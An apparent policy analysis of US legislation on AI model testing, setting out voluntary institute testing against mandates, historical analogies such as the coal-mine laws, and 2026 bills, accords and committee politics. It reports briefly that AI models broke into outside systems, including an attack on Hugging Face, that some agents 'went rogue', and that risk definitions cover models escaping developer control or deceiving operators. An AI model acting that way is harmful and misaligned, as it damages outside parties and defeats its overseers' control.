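A law that required developers to submit their models and punished those that refused would close the largest gap in voluntary testing. Some people who want such a mandate support the voluntary bills as a first step. Others expect a voluntary program to delay a mandate by making it look unnecessary.

### The stepping-stone argument

The argument for starting with voluntary testing has five premises:

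1. Officials cannot fairly punish a company for failing a test unless the test is valid.
2. They need trained staff to run the test and defend the result in court.
3. Companies and the public have to trust the institution that does the testing.
4. Voluntary testing builds the tests, the staff and the trust.
5. Once these exist, lawmakers will make testing compulsory.

How good the tests need to be depends on what Congress requires. If a bad score could keep a model off the market, a court may ask why a score of 67 percent is dangerous and 60 percent is not. The tests don't need to be nearly as good if developers only have to give officials information or access. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report their own test results before the institute existed, so officials can require some reporting before testing methods are well developed.

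Voluntary work has produced part of what a mandate would need. The institute has completed more than 40 evaluations and run tests with its British counterpart. But it lost two directors in 2026 and can afford perhaps 20 staff, so what it has built could easily disappear. Congress could also build capacity by funding the institute now and setting a date, perhaps three years away, after which developers must submit their models for testing.

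The prediction about lawmakers is the weakest premise. A capable institute answers the objection that the government would not know what to do with the models, but it doesn't address Cruz's main objections, which are that regulation favors large companies and helps China.

### The argument that voluntary testing delays a mandate

Opponents of mandatory testing can offer a voluntary program as an alternative. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules for companies that voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested the institute as the companies' main point of contact, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

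OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar distinction in Washington in June 2026. According to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wanted more money and scientists for the Commerce Department's testing but no requirement for federal approval before a release. A company can sincerely want both, so Congress can infer little from its support for the institute about whether it would accept mandatory testing.

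On September 29, Trump and technology executives signed a joint commitment that made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's principles but did not commit to any legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The same day, Cruz blocked a bill that would have required developers to give the government early access to their models. The timing fits the theory that voluntary promises reduce pressure for mandatory rules, but Cruz would probably have blocked the bill anyway. He had opposed AI regulation for years and objected that the bill gave the Commerce Department too much power.

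One sentence in the commitment itself also supports the stepping-stone view. It says Congress or regulators might eventually have good reason to make the companies' promises binding, Roll Call reported.

The institute's dependence on the developers could do more lasting damage than a well-timed announcement. Its staff know better than anyone which models they did not see and which requests a company refused, and this is the best evidence for a mandate. But they also need five companies to keep cooperating, and a director who told Congress that one had withheld a model might lose access to its next one.

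### Coal mines: compulsion after disasters

The Bureau of Mines is the longest federal example of a research agency that later gained enforcement powers. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which regulates mines today, sets out the bureau's legal powers in its *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*.

| Law | Disasters that preceded it | Federal power |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Monongah, West Virginia, 1907 (about 360 deaths); Cherry, Illinois, 1909 (259) | Research and investigation only |
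| 1941 | Several explosions in 1940, including Bartley, West Virginia (91) | Right to enter coal mines |
| 1947 | Centralia, Illinois, 1947 (111) | Safety standards for one year, with no enforcement |
| 1952 | West Frankfort, Illinois, 1951 (119) | Yearly inspections of certain mines and orders to withdraw miners from imminent danger |
| 1969 | Farmington, West Virginia, 1968 (78) | Fines for breaking safety standards, and coverage of surface coal mines |

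The Bureau's early work did help the later laws. Its experiments showed that coal dust could explode without gas and that spreading crushed limestone in the tunnels could stop the explosion. The 1952 law required this treatment in many mines. By then the Bureau also had 11 years of inspection experience.

But for its first 31 years the Bureau could not enter a mine without the owner's permission, and it had no real enforcement powers for its first 42. Tens of thousands of coal miners died in accidents during that time. Some of that delay had other causes. Until 1937 the Supreme Court read Congress's power over commerce narrowly, and in 1936 it held that producing coal was a local activity.

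The 1941 law gave federal inspectors "no power to require compliance with their recommendations" (Forbes, 1954, *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*). Before the Centralia explosion, inspectors had reported dangerous coal dust in the mine but could not make the company remove it. The inspectors' findings alone were not enough to make Congress act. It passed the 1952 law less than seven months after the West Frankfort explosion.

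Some coal companies accepted binding safety rules by contract before Congress imposed them. In 1946, after seizing the soft-coal mines during a strike, the government agreed on a federal safety code with the miners' union. Wage agreements between the union and the companies included a revised code from 1952, according to *Administration Of The Federal Coal-Mine Safety Act, 1952-61*. AI developers face no union with comparable power, but a large customer or an insurer could ask for similar contract terms.

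The Bureau also worked to develop the country's mineral resources, so in 1973 the Interior Department moved enforcement to a separate agency to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. As a tester, the AI institute might be the best place to develop a compulsory test. But it is also the AI industry's main contact in government, so it might be a poor place to enforce that test.

### Encryption products: a rule for buyers

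In January 1994 NIST published its standard for encryption modules, the parts of products that encrypt data. Federal agencies had to follow it unless the agency's head granted a waiver. In July 1995 NIST and its Canadian partner opened the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, in which private laboratories test modules against the standard. Before then, agencies could accept a manufacturer's written statement that its product complied.

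Congress passed the Federal Information Security Management Act in 2002, after years of audits had found weak security at federal agencies. The act ended the waivers. The program is binding because it limits what agencies may buy, so vendors can stay out if they are willing to lose federal customers.

This history fits poorly with the stepping-stone argument because the government required agencies to buy compliant products before it had a program to check them. Vendors that wanted federal sales then paid laboratories for testing, which helped fund testing capacity. The tests were useful, as laboratories in an early NIST tally had found security flaws in nearly half of the modules they tested.

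However, validation under the program can take more than a year, and a vendor that fixes a flaw may have to get the new version validated. Meanwhile, an agency may have to choose between the approved version and the safer one. This problem would be much worse for AI models, which developers update every few months.

Trust in NIST's encryption work also suffered in 2013, when leaked documents suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened a random number generator in a NIST standard. NIST then advised against using the generator. Outside cryptographers had been suspicious of it for years, since the standard was public and they could examine it. They cannot examine the AI hacking benchmark that the NSA now helps run, because it is classified.

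### Voting machines: federal guidelines in state law

The Federal Election Commission issued voluntary standards for voting machines in 1990. By the time of the disputed Florida count in the 2000 presidential election, many states already required machines to meet them, so it did not take a disaster to make the standards mandatory in those states.

The Florida dispute did lead Congress to create a stronger program. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 set some binding requirements, such as giving voters a chance to correct a ballot before casting it, and created the Election Assistance Commission to adopt more detailed guidelines. The commission adopted its first guidelines in 2005. NIST helps write the guidelines and evaluates the laboratories that test voting machines.

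Those guidelines are still voluntary under federal law, but most states require at least part of the federal process. Some require full federal certification, while others accept a test against the guidelines or a report from a federally accredited laboratory. Few manufacturers could afford to skip the tests, because they would lose too much of the market.

Voting machines fit the stepping-stone argument better than the other examples do. The federal government developed a test that most states could not easily have designed, and states made it mandatory. But states that rely on a federal test also depend on the federal body that maintains it. For about four years from the end of 2010, the commission had too few members to adopt new guidelines, so states had to rely on those from 2005.

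### Self-driving cars: still voluntary after a death

In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, invited developers of self-driving cars to publish safety assessments of their own systems. That month the House passed a bill by voice vote that would have made such assessments mandatory and overridden state rules on how the cars perform. The Senate version never got a floor vote.

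In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had not published an assessment. In November 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents, recommended that the highway agency require assessments and evaluate them. The agency did neither. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes, but at the end of 2025 no federal rule required them to publish an assessment.

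So Congress may not act even after a death, a clear recommendation from investigators and a bill that has passed one chamber. The crash-reporting order is still encouraging, because the highway agency could issue it under powers it already had, but the AI institute has no such powers and would have to wait for Congress to grant them.

The four histories suggest that testing capacity influences what a mandate contains more than whether Congress passes one. Four cases are too few to show how often voluntary programs become mandatory, especially since people remember the mine laws better than programs that faded away.

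### How far these routes reach AI

After models from OpenAI and other developers broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, the first federal response was the White House's voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). By mid-September, two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

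It is too early to conclude from this that Congress will not act. The 1969 mine law came 13 months after the Farmington explosion, and OpenAI disclosed its model's attack on Hugging Face only in July 2026. But the AI incidents did not have a death toll close to that of a mine explosion, and waiting for one that did before legislating would be a terrible plan.

A purchasing rule could require agencies to buy only models that the institute or an accredited laboratory had tested. The institute already helps assess AI for a government purchasing platform. Such a rule would not need a disaster to prompt it, and it would face less opposition because it would apply only to what agencies buy, not to private sales. It would not cover models that developers keep for their own staff.

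Some states have acted on frontier AI before there was a federal test to adopt. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists frontier safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois as a common baseline. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", in which states set requirements that Congress later writes into national law. A state could still require a federal test, as most do for voting machines, but only if it can see the test. The White House does not plan to publish its new framework, according to Axios, as quoted in *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (Masnick, 2026).

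Federal law could also prevent states from making testing mandatory. The Great American AI Act draft would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would replace some of them with federal duties for large developers. That may be a good trade if the federal duties are strong, but states could not strengthen them during those three years.

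### Clauses that help or hinder a later mandate

The House bill lets the Commerce secretary commission a study of whether to make the institute a separate agency. The study could recommend "any additional authority", which might include the power to require that models be submitted for testing. A secretary who opposed that power could choose not to commission the study.

The duty to define a "covered artificial intelligence system" is more useful for a later mandate because officials have to carry it out. A mandate has to identify the models it applies to, and Congress could refer to a definition that officials had already used for several years. But the prospect of a mandate would also give developers a reason to lobby for a narrow definition, which might make it less useful.

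The House Science Committee's version would require the institute's director to assess whether developers were voluntarily adopting its standards and, if not, what stopped them. This assessment could provide the best evidence on whether to make the standards compulsory. If it showed that two leading developers had ignored an important standard, Congress would have a specific reason to require that standard. But the bill does not list the assessment among the contents of the annual report, so members might have to ask for it.

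Buyers and states would need published standards to require testing. They could use the Senate bill's best practices or the standards the House bill would have the institute support. The House committee made this harder when it deleted the duty to publish those standards.

The ban on regulatory use hurts the prospects for a mandate more. The 1947 mine law gave federal inspectors no enforcement power, but it had them report violations to the state mine agency, which might have that power. The House bill would forbid states from using information a developer gave the institute to regulate that developer. If Congress later created a regulator, the regulator would start without those records unless Congress also changed the ban.

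The ban might even complicate licensing outside auditors, which can also count as "covered entities" under the bill. An auditor that had shared its methods with the institute could argue that the government may not use them to deny it a license. Congress could easily fix this problem in a later law if someone noticed it.

The five-year expiry is short compared with the 31 years the Bureau of Mines waited for access to mines. The 1947 mine standards lapsed after one year, and Congress did not replace them until after the West Frankfort explosion. An expiry date could help supporters of a mandate, because Congress would have to reconsider the institute and could add powers when renewing it, but it would also let opponents end the program without having to repeal it.

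### What sponsors, companies and safety groups want next

Cantwell's position changed in 2026. In February she reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which relies on voluntary standards. On October 7 she proposed that NIST write enforceable standards and that developers not release covered models until an independent audit had confirmed compliance, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

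Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes this change as an evolution of her earlier work amid rapidly growing concern about safety. A committee aide said that national security experts might test whether a model could design a weapon, while outside testers might look for agents that deceive their operators. The proposal has no legislative text, and its penalties are undecided. Her change is good evidence for a modest form of the stepping-stone argument, because the incidents gave her a stronger reason to seek a mandate and she could build it around an existing agency, NIST.

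Obernolte is pursuing voluntary testing and compulsory audits at the same time. A month after the committee approved his bill on the institute, he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that his earlier draft with Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have the institute certify the organizations that audit large developers. The institute would do roughly what NIST does for voting machine laboratories. It would also face less conflict between its roles than if it negotiated for access to a model and then punished the developer.

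OpenAI also moved toward mandatory testing in September, when it asked Congress to require independent assessment, incident reporting and alignment evaluations that a model must pass before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). This does not necessarily contradict Altman's position in June, because a company or an auditor could run the evaluations without a federal official approving the release. Stanciuc points out that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

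In *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, Shah (2026) attributes OpenAI's new emphasis to concern that AI could speed up its own development, after some of the company's agents went rogue. The institute's testing had changed too little between June and September to explain the new emphasis.

Safety groups have mostly treated voluntary testing as useful but insufficient. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), they acknowledged progress on voluntary agreements but asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government. The Alliance for Secure AI signed the letter after endorsing the voluntary Senate bill in February, so supporting the institute did not reduce that group's demand for a mandate.

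The groups also asked Congress to let states go further than any federal law. In June, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had already attacked the draft Great American AI Act for turning the present floor under state laws into a "federal ceiling".

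## Why Congress advanced testing capacity before testing mandates

In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to write the institute into law. Members of both parties have also proposed requiring frontier developers to undergo tests or audits, but no committee in the current Congress appears to have approved any of those proposals. The committee votes support only part of the conclusion that Congress will readily build testing capacity but won't compel anyone to use it.

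### What the committees approved

On one day in July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved three AI bills by voice vote. Two were capacity bills, the Future of AI Innovation Act and the TEST AI Act. The third, from Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have required developers of some high-impact systems to certify that they met federal testing standards. That would have been a legal duty, though a weak one because companies would have vouched for themselves. In the current Congress the committee has approved neither of the capacity bills nor a mandate, so the clearest contrast comes from the House in 2026.

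No capacity bill has become law either. The House bill had seen no further action by mid-November, almost five months after the committee vote. Later that month, two senators still hoped to attach chip export limits to the annual defense authorization bill, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting. Supporters of the institute could try the same route, as they did in 2024.

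The unanimous House vote is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a chair who chooses the bills and discourages awkward amendments will get many unanimous votes. The Science Committee took up ten AI bills that day, and Roll Call reported opposition to only two, from one Republican each. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull a bill on data centers if she offered an amendment about their effects on nearby communities.

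### One draft becomes two bills

Obernolte and Trahan first combined testing capacity and mandates in one draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated June 2, included a statutory institute, audits of frontier developers and a three-year override of state laws on AI model development. It also had sections on school programs, fraud, cybersecurity and free speech. The title on research covered testbeds, prize competitions and temporary fellows, much like the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act.

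The draft defined a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways. These included helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaping its developer's control. Leading developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo twice-yearly independent audits, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The institute would have analyzed the audit reports.

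The sponsors then split the draft. The codification bill cleared committee in June. Obernolte put the audits into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which he introduced on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Trahan. Ripon Advance reported that the bill also required incident reports and model cards, which are public summaries of a model's properties, and placed heavier duties on larger developers.

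In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a September markup. After OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face, he wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). But Faisal reports that the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said in September that the bill would no longer advance.

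Obernolte and Trahan released a revised outline in November. It would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. Developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue would have to submit to outside evaluations, and the government could order corrections if a developer left serious risks unaddressed. The June draft had set the threshold for a "large frontier developer" at $500 million, so the revision would cover fewer companies.

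### The Senate talks and the blocked bill

Thune, now the Senate majority leader, was meanwhile working with Klobuchar and Cruz on a successor to the 2024 certification bill. The senators discussed letting the commerce secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This obligation, which lawyers call a duty of care, would let the government question a developer's precautions without specifying a test.

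Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators soon disagreed over how far the bill should go. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not taking part in the talks. On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill and the committee would not act before the November election. According to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the election.

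That day Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

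Cruz blocked the bill by objecting to it. Roll Call reported that he said it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, warned against legislating hastily and cited competition with China.

Warner's bill did not yet have a number, so no committee could have considered it, and he probably expected an objection. Senators often block bills privately, but his request made Cruz object in public. One objection does not show how the other senators would have voted. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for mandatory testing before release in an op-ed published the same day. Warner has promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

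### The White House accord

While the Senate declined to take up Warner's bill, Trump met technology executives at the White House. They signed what the administration calls an accord, under which companies rely on internal controls and outside review. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies preparing huge stock offerings would restrain themselves if it hurt their share price.

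The administration later added deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know all the standards. The six include Meta, which had no agreement with the institute in May, but not Microsoft, which has one.

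The accord makes it harder to argue that the companies object to audits as such. A law could add what the accord lacks, such as federal licensing of auditors and penalties for companies that refuse to be audited.

### Who would pay

The political scientist Theodore Lowi argued in *American Business, Public Policy, Case-Studies, and Political Theory* (1964) that different kinds of policy produce different kinds of politics. When the government hands out benefits in small pieces, such as local research grants, nobody can easily tell who loses. Members of Congress support one another's projects, and committees settle most of the details quietly. A regulation imposes requirements on particular people, who know what they stand to lose and fight it.

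In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or many. A testing mandate would put most of its costs on a handful of companies while spreading its benefits across the public. Wilson thought such a law usually needed a skilled advocate to rouse public opinion, often after a scandal, because those who bear the costs have a much stronger reason to organize than any one citizen does.

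This fits the 2026 proposals well. Waiting 45 days to release a model could be expensive for a developer whose rivals release new models every few months. The institute's $10 million comes to about three cents a year per American, and no company has to take part.

But the theory does not fit every vote. The 2024 certification bill would have imposed costs on companies and still passed by voice vote. Seven senators on the same committee voted against the CREATE AI Act, which would have provided computing for researchers.

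Lowi's account also helps explain the institute's tiny budget. In fiscal 2026 Congress greatly increased NIST's funding for members' local projects, but not its funding for the institute. A member can announce a new building at a local university, but few voters will notice an extra chemist at NIST. The institute makes few enemies because it costs little, but its work gives most members little reason to fight for it.

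### Laboratories and companies

Members with national laboratories in their states had an obvious reason to sponsor the TEST AI Act. All four leaders of the National Labs Caucus support the current version, but it has not left committee. The House codification bill, which mainly concerns an office at NIST, got further.

A mandate could also give the laboratories work. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI. Developers would have to submit information before deploying their systems, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Hawley's office, 2025). A year later the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan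 moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Local interest in the laboratories has not been enough to move either kind of bill.

Support from AI companies explains Congress's approach better in 2024 than in 2026. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the voluntary Senate bill before its 2024 markup. But by September 2026 leading executives were asking for regulation, and Trump and Congress were in no hurry to provide it, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-police".

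The companies did not agree on which rules they wanted. OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks, while Anthropic was skeptical, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Democrats and safety groups shared the concern that the talks would let the industry police itself. The industry's general call for regulation did not move Congress further, though agreement on specific rules might have.

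### Which committee gets the bill

The House Science Committee could approve the codification bill because it oversees NIST. The FRONTIER Act's stated purpose is "Federal oversight" of frontier AI in interstate and foreign commerce (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Such commerce is under the Energy and Commerce Committee's jurisdiction, so the Science Committee could not have sent the audits to the floor on its own. The original draft would have involved still more committees because it covered education, financial crime and cybersecurity.

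Faisal blames much of the delay on committee leaders competing for credit and control. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, has proposed a separate Senate committee on AI with the power to subpoena executives. This would let members bypass the existing committees, though the chairs of those committees may not welcome it.

Jurisdiction explains much less in the Senate, where the Commerce Committee has the Future of AI Innovation Act, the TEST AI Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Cruz, the committee's chair, prefers light regulation. In 2025 he proposed letting AI companies seek decade-long waivers from federal rules, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). But he has left the voluntary bills in committee too, so his opposition to mandates cannot be the only reason Senate bills have stalled.

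### The dispute over state laws

Dividing the Great American AI Act removed both the compulsory audits and the override of state laws from the codification bill, so the House comparison can't show which obstacle mattered more. Other proposals help separate their effects.

In September Roll Call reported that Obernolte and Trahan's measure would still override state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates. Warner's bill apparently did not address state laws, since Cruz complained that federal standards had to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a provision that would have pressed states to suspend their AI laws in exchange for federal money. The provision would not have imposed federal duties in place of those laws.

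| Federal duties on developers | Overrides state AI laws | Leaves most state AI laws in place |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Obernolte and Trahan's measure: some Democrats and safety groups object | Warner's bill: Cruz blocked it |
| None | The 2025 provision: the Senate struck it, 99–1 | House codification bill: committee approved it unanimously |

Four cases are too few to settle the question, but they suggest how a mandate stalls. Important Republicans want any federal duties to replace state laws, while many Democrats won't give up those laws for federal duties they consider weak. Cantwell, for example, has said she opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak, so agreement depends partly on the standard's strength.

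The codification bill mostly avoids this bargain. It would limit how states use information that companies share with the institute, but states could still regulate AI. A member could therefore vote for the institute without deciding whether Washington or the states should regulate developers. This explains the House result better than the location of laboratories does, and also why the audits were hard to pass even after their sponsors separated them from codification.

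### The president's position

Trump's opposition gave Republicans another reason to avoid a mandate. On September 14 he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He softened his tone by November, but he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). His science adviser, Kratsios, supports writing the institute into law, so the House committee's vote matched the administration's position.

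The administration showed that it can act without a new law when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in the summer. Trump may therefore see less need for a statute that would require him to follow a fixed process. Trahan thought the export controls made legislation more necessary, because officials were deciding who got access to a model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Warner and four other Senate Democrats also sent a letter demanding answers about the government's standards for judging national security risks (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

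Trump's opposition cannot explain why the certification bill did not get a floor vote in 2024, when Biden was president, although a committee did approve a mandate that year. Control of the White House and the Senate both changed in January 2025, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference since then is due to Trump and how much to Cruz.

### Doubt about what to test

Members who want compulsion have proposed very different ways to do it.

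| Proposal | Who would check developers | Main duty | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Energy Department | Submit information before deployment | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Warner's first bill, July 2026 | NSA | Provide weights and running details 21 days before release | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Outside auditors | Undergo audits and report incidents | House committee chair stopped it |
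| Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz talks | Commerce secretary | Prove reasonable precautions on request | Stalled in September |
| Warner's second bill, September 2026 | AI Safety Board | Provide access 45 days before release | Cruz blocked it |

Warner changed both the testing agency and the waiting period within about ten weeks. His first bill had no cosponsors, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) describes the bill's minimum fine of $100,000 for each day a model stayed available in violation of the law. A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in about $13.7 million a day, so it might prefer to pay the minimum fine, less than 1 percent of its revenue, rather than comply.

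The Great American AI Act draft shows how hard it can be to define a passing result. Under the draft, a developer's precautions would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose auditors expect a model to produce $20 billion in benefits and think it might cause a $1 trillion disaster. The benefits outweigh the expected loss only if the chance of disaster is below 2 percent. No current test can reliably distinguish a 1 percent chance of disaster from a 3 percent chance, and the auditors would also have to estimate the benefits of a model that nobody had used yet.

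Senator Warner's office (2026) says he has also proposed having NIST lead the testing of models in a bill against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This narrower harm is easier to test for, because testers can identify such material much more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

Doubt about tests probably makes it harder for supporters of a mandate to agree on one bill. But it was not among the main reasons Cruz gave for objecting on September 29, and it does not explain why Congress has not required even basic incident reporting, which needs no test.

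### Why bills without open opponents stalled

Even if these explanations are right, it is unsurprising that the capacity bills have stalled. Congress enacts only a few percent of the bills its members introduce, and a quiet committee vote does little to improve a bill's chances if nobody with power pushes it further.

The Senate can pass small bills by unanimous consent, so a shortage of floor time doesn't fully explain why the Future of AI Innovation Act and the TEST AI Act have not passed. Belmore reported that two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, had passed the Senate and were going to the House. The two AI bills could in principle pass the same way. A senator may be blocking them privately, or their sponsors may not have pressed hard enough.

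Sponsors may also have a reason to hold back a bill that could pass easily. Members who want the institute but dislike audits might accept a package that contains both, but they would have no such incentive if Congress had already written the institute into law. There is no public evidence that Obernolte is holding a bill back for this reason.

Democrats are set to control both chambers from January 2027, according to Faisal, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey is expected to lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Republican chairs were the main obstacle, committees should start approving mandates fairly soon. Those mandates would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and probably Trump's signature, so under new chairs the audits could pass committee for the first time and still not become law.
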